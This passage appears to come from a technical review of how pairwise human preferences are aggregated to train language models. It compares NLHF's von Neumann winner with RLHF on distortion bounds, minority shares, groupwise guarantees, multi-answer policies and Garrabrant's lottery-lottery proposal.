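These gains are little evidence for or against the von Neumann winner as a target. GPT-4o gives each response a single rating, so the pairs for a given prompt cannot form a cycle. The baseline also lacked the fresh responses and GPT-4o's own answers. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers, or stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds, the score fell by 6 to 10 points. They acknowledge that the theory's convergence guarantees do not apply to the practical method.

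The evaluation has further weaknesses. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, and it always received the responses in the same order, with its own last. Each result comes from a single training run in 2024, and changing the learning rate alone moved win rates by 5 to 10 points. When a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as the rater, 62 percent of Llama's gain remained, but GPT-4o was still the judge.

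All the language model experiments used research models, and none of these papers reports the method's use in a released product. Halpern and colleagues refer to "deployed NLHF" when describing the KL penalty, but they do not name a model trained this way.

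## What the target does to average welfare and to minorities

A von Neumann winner pleases a randomly chosen person at least half the time, but people may still be poorly served on average. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer response A to response B by 0.1 points on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the other 49 percent prefer B by 1 point. If everyone answers without error, A wins by 51 to 49 and gets all the probability. But among 100 people, choosing B would give its supporters a total gain of 49 points, more than nine times the 5.1 points that A's supporters gain from A.

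### How errors can reveal intensity

People who barely care which response they get may sometimes pick the one they like less. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer A by 0.1, 49 percent prefer B by a full point, and each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model with η = 5. Those who prefer A then choose it only 62 percent of the time, while those who prefer B choose it 99.3 percent of the time. A wins 0.51 × 0.62 + 0.49 × 0.007, or about 32 percent of comparisons. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF both select B.

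This works only if errors are fairly common. Once η passes about 39, people with the weak preference answer correctly 98 percent of the time, and A wins again. A developer could also lose the information by asking each annotator the same question many times and keeping only their most frequent answer.

The argument also assumes that people make more errors when less is at stake for them. This may be false if errors come from the difficulty of the question. For example, a patient may have a lot to gain from getting the correct medical answer but be unable to tell which of two answers is correct.

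Even if the Bradley-Terry model is right for every person, comparisons don't always identify the response with the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that the logistic curve distorts differences in utility. With η = 5, doubling the difference in a person's utility between two responses from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance that they choose the one they prefer only from 92 to 99 percent. Two populations can therefore produce the same win rates but differ in which response has the highest average utility.

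### The best guarantee from comparisons alone

Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it relies on voters' rankings rather than their utilities. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means the rule always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of NLHF and RLHF under four assumptions:

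- Each person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, and η is the same for everyone.
- The developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from a distribution that includes every response.
- The number of people who supply comparisons grows without limit.

They proved that the distortion of NLHF is at most

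D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This equals (1/2 + o(1))η, where the o(1) term vanishes as η grows. The bound holds for any number of responses and any reference model. If the developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the benchmark is the best policy that is no farther from the reference model than the trained policy is.

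The proof takes four steps.

1. NLHF wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. For a person with utilities u(x) and u(y), the probability of choosing x over y is at most 1/2 + η(u(x)/4 − ℓu(y)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. This is true because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/4, and flattens as the difference grows.
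3. Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the best policy, and average over people and responses. The win rate is at least one half, so the average utility of NLHF divided by 4 must be at least ℓ times the best average utility.
4. The ratio of the best average utility to that of NLHF is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η).

No rule can guarantee a lower distortion when each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every contest is a tie. With η = 5, suppose 2.5 percent of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every pair splits 50 to 50. The special response has an average utility about 2.5 times that of any other, but no rule can identify it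 from the votes.

If each person supplies several comparisons, a rule could look for patterns in individual answers. Even then, the lower bound applies to every rule that gives at most 1/n of the probability to an option that loses to all n − 1 others. Borda and the von Neumann winner both meet this condition.

| η | Correct answers when utilities differ by 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
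|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people choose the worst possible response over the best in 1 percent of comparisons, η is about 4.6 and NLHF achieves at least 43 percent of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

The guarantee is limited in practice because it requires enough data on every response. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the developer needs well over a million comparisons for a single prompt. The distortion ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no rule could have a distortion above 2.

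### Why RLHF can do much worse

Without a KL penalty, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is always greater than D(η) when there are at least three responses, and at least (1 − o(1))η as η grows, which is about twice the distortion of NLHF. Their upper bound is D(η) squared. The proof has to use the inequality from step 2 twice because Borda compares its winner with the best policy only through their results against other responses, whereas NLHF compares its policy with the best one directly.

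A limit on the KL divergence can make RLHF exponentially worse. Gölz and colleagues' construction uses three responses, and the numbers below illustrate it with η = 10.

| People | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 of 10,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

X is worth about 0.1 on average and Y only 0.0002. Nearly everyone prefers Z to both, but Y's two supporters almost always choose it over Z, while the votes for X over Z are mostly errors. As a result, Y beats Z in 0.025 percent of their comparisons, and X beats Z in 0.022 percent of theirs. If Z appears in the data 25,000 times as often as X or Y, this small difference outweighs X's 73 percent win rate against Y, and the reward model scores Y above X.

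This would do no harm if the trained model could switch to Z. But suppose the reference model almost never produces Z and gives X and Y about half the probability each. A moderate KL limit then lets the developer move nearly all the probability to X or to Y, but not to Z. RLHF moves it to Y, which gives about one five-hundredth of the utility of X. NLHF has a distortion of at most 5 here because it uses the direct contest between X and Y.

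The construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two distributions match. RLHF was later found to be capable of near-optimal performance in that case, as mentioned in the case for Borda, which suggests that the mismatch is the main cause of the exponential loss.

RLHF has no finite bound for a given η if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, ranked models with the same kind of fit and deliberately showed new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues think this is a reason for concern about its rankings, though they did not measure any loss in its data.

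Asking more informative questions may help more than changing the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also help, and the time someone takes to answer may indicate how strongly they feel. A developer with this information could optimize average utility directly, or a measure that gives more weight to people who are badly off.

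### Separate guarantees for overlapping groups

Average utility can be good even when one group gets a bad result. If half of all users value only response X and the other half only response Y, every fixed lottery over X and Y has an average utility of 0.5. A model that can tell the two groups apart could give each user their favourite and raise the average to 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to models that know which groups a user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can solve a separate game for each. But a user may be both a teacher and a Spanish speaker, and K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K combinations, most with very little data. The paper's method, GLHF, keeps one lottery for each group and combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. It then updates those lotteries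 after the user makes a single comparison.

With enough comparisons, GLHF achieves a distortion of at most D(η) in every group at once, measured against that group's best fixed lottery. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. If the learner chooses pairs that include a response it is likely to give, the number needed grows with the number of responses instead of the number of pairs.

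The guarantee improves when members of a group agree. Let R be the extra average utility that a group would gain if each member received their own favourite instead of the group's best fixed lottery. Apart from sampling error, GLHF loses at most (D(η) − 1)R compared with that lottery. With η = 5 and R = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.08. If everyone in the group shares a favourite that the KL limit allows, R is zero and the loss disappears.

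Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. This is better evidence than a test on a purely artificial population because the ratings are real. But the comparisons were simulated, so the study can't show whether real people's errors reveal how much they care.

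Robust lotteries protect groups when the model can't adapt to the user, but they compare win rates instead of utilities. Both approaches require the developer to name the groups in advance.

### Why a different payoff does not give a minority its share

Without group labels, the von Neumann winner can give no weight to a large minority's preferences. If 51 percent of people prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, it never produces B.

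Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff could solve this. They replaced the win rate P(a,b) in the game with Ψ(P(a,b)), where Ψ can be any function, and assumed that no two responses tie.

- The game always selects a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ is at least Ψ(1/2) for every win rate above one half and less than Ψ(1/2) for every win rate below it.
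- If Ψ is continuous at one half, the game always selects from the Smith set if and only if it also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every win rate t.

The second condition makes the game the same for both players and allows many payoffs, including the log odds, log(t/(1 − t)). In the running example, log odds give A 58 percent, B 14 percent and C 28 percent, almost the same as the 57, 14 and 29 percent from ordinary margins.

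These results also help show which errors in a preference model matter. A model that gets the size of every majority wrong still leads to the Condorcet winner if it gets the direction of every majority right and treats each response as tied with itself. To guarantee a choice from the Smith set, its estimated probabilities that a is preferred to b and that b is preferred to a must also add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not ensure this.

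Shi and colleagues then considered preference matching, a target that preserves minority views. Under the Bradley-Terry model with η = 1, it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's score. Two responses that split the population 51 to 49 would get probabilities of 51 and 49 percent. But if all the scores differ, the highest-scoring response is a Condorcet winner, so any payoff that respects Condorcet winners gives that response all the probability.

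The problem remains even if we give up Condorcet winners. Shi and colleagues proved that no payoff that meets two practical conditions can reproduce every possible target as the game's only equilibrium. First, a response must have the same payoff against itself in every game. Second, the payoff between two different responses must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities. Neither the payoff in the first condition nor the function in the second may depend on the number of responses.

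If the target is the only equilibrium and gives every response positive probability, its payoff against each one must be the same. So if a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another, the payoffs against all the remaining responses must change by the same amount. The proof shows that no function meeting the two conditions can satisfy this requirement for all targets and still leave only one equilibrium.

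A payoff that depends on the number of responses, n, can work. Suppose response i gets −p(j)/p(i) against a different response j and n − 1 against itself, where p is the target. The target's expected payoff against j is then −(n − 1)p(j) + (n − 1)p(j), which is zero for every j. But a developer can't count all the responses a language model might produce.

### Giving minorities a share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a rule that aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first, without depending on an equilibrium. Random dictatorship achieves this exactly, but it requires knowing people's first choices, which pairwise win rates don't determine. For example, every contest is tied if half the population ranks A > B > C and half ranks C > B > A, and also if half ranks B > A > C and half ranks C > A > B. Nobody ranks B first in the first case, but half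 the population does in the second.

Win rates do set an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. Everyone who ranks A first prefers it to every other response, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. The rule gives each response a probability proportional to this limit.

| Response | Lowest win rate | Probability under the rule | True share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
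| A | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 26% | 30% |

The limits in the running example add up to 1.15, so every response gets at least 1/1.15, or 87 percent, of its share of first choices. With two responses, the limits add up to 1, and a 51 to 49 split produces probabilities of exactly 51 and 49 percent. But with M responses, no rule based on pairwise win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share in all populations.

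The main drawback is that the rule does not always choose a Condorcet winner. No rule can do so and also guarantee minorities some fixed part of their share. If 51 percent rank a response first, it is the Condorcet winner and would have to get all the probability, which leaves none for the responses the other 49 percent prefer. The rule isn't clone-proof either. If we add an exact copy of B to the running example, the limits for the four responses are 45, 40, 40 and 30 percent, and the combined probability of B and its copy rises from 35 to 52 percent.

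*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also includes a setting that gradually shifts probability toward the response with the highest limit, until at the extreme the rule becomes minimax. The paper tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and measured how often each policy beat a film drawn at random. RLHF won 78 percent of the time and NLHF 77 percent, but both gave no probability to at least one film that somebody ranked first. The most proportional version won 60 percent of the time but gave every film at least 49 percent of its share.

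The results for language models were less clear. In a test with ten colours, the most proportional version beat the original model less often than DPO did (62 percent of the time against 86), but it gave every group at least 9 percent of its share, whereas DPO left at least one group with almost none. On ordinary instructions with groups based on expertise, the two methods had similar win rates (76 and 77 percent) and gave the worst-served group a similar fraction of its share (14 and 13 percent). GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses, so this is weak evidence about real users.

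### Offering several answers

On any given occasion, a proportional lottery still gives many people a response they don't want. A developer can serve more people by showing several responses and letting each user choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that k independent draws from a suitable policy can win at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any single response, which is two thirds for two draws, three quarters for three and 90 percent for nine. No method can guarantee more in general.

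Drawing more responses from an NLHF policy may add almost nothing. If 51 percent of users prefer A to B, the policy always returns A, so users who prefer B see only copies of A. Cai and Zheng instead propose a policy from a game with k + 1 players, each trying to produce a response that the user prefers to all the others. When every player uses the same policy, each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of winning. At equilibrium, a player who switches to another policy still wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. So at least k/(k + 1) of the time, the user likes one of the other k players' responses at least as much as that player's.

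In the 51 to 49 example with two draws, this policy chooses A with a probability of 50.5 percent on each draw. Someone who prefers B is disappointed only if both draws are A. The pair does at least as well as a single rival response 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two draws from the NLHF policy. Showing one A and one B would satisfy everyone, but the developer would have to train the model to choose whole sets of answers.

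Before training, the developer has to decide how many answers users will see. Cai and Zheng's guarantee for a policy designed for three answers falls to one quarter if users see only one, whereas NLHF guarantees one half. The theory also assumes that users, or a system acting for them, can recognise the best answer without effort. Cai and Zheng note that, with two or more answers, self-play that doesn't store past policies is not generally guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

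### When the Condorcet winner is a poor compromise

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant objected in 2022 that a Condorcet winner can be a compromise that almost nobody values. Suppose 100 people have these utilities:

| People | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If people answer without error, Z beats both X and Y by 51 to 49, so the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on Z. Z's average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.49 for a coin flip between X and Y. If people compare lotteries by expected utility, 98 of the 100 would prefer the coin flip.

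Garrabrant proposes letting people vote between lotteries instead of single options. The coin flip can lose such a vote, because a lottery of 51 percent X, 48 percent Y and 1 percent Z is better for X's 49 supporters and for the two people who like Z. Lotteries can therefore form cycles, as options can, and the proposal again resolves them by chance. A maximal lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. When a random person compares a lottery drawn from it with any other lottery, the drawn one wins at least as often as it loses.

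For some populations we can find one. Suppose three equal groups each value only their own favourite among three options. We can draw a lottery at random so that each option's probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3 and the three probabilities always add up to one. If a rival lottery gives an option probability x, that option's supporters prefer the rival at most 1.5x of the time. Since the rival's three probabilities also add up to one, on average at most 1.5 of the three groups, or half the population, prefer it.

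Garrabrant proposed the rule without a general proof that such a distribution exists. Von Neumann's theorem covers games with finitely many moves, but there are infinitely many lotteries even over two options. The usual extension to infinite games requires payoffs to change gradually, whereas here a tiny change in a lottery can reverse a whole group's vote. If only whole-percentage probabilities are allowed, von Neumann's theorem applies, but the guarantee then covers only rivals that also use whole percentages. There are 5,151 such lotteries over three options and more than four trillion over ten.

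One reply is that the objection depends on expected utility. If people judge risks by pairwise comparison, as in Brandl and Brandt's version of Arrow's theorem, supporters of X and Y are indifferent between Z and the coin flip. But few people would accept that a near-worthless outcome is as good as an even chance of their favourite.

A stronger reply is that realistic errors can prevent the problem. If the same 100 people answer with η = 5, X and Y each beat Z by about 73 to 27, because the people who barely prefer Z choose it only slightly more than half the time. The von Neumann winner then gives Z zero probability. When answers contain almost no errors, the objection still applies, but a developer can't use ordinary comparisons to distinguish this population from one with the same rankings in which Z is worth 0.99 to nearly everyone. To apply Garrabrant's rule, the developer would have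 to estimate each person's utilities or ask people to compare lotteries.
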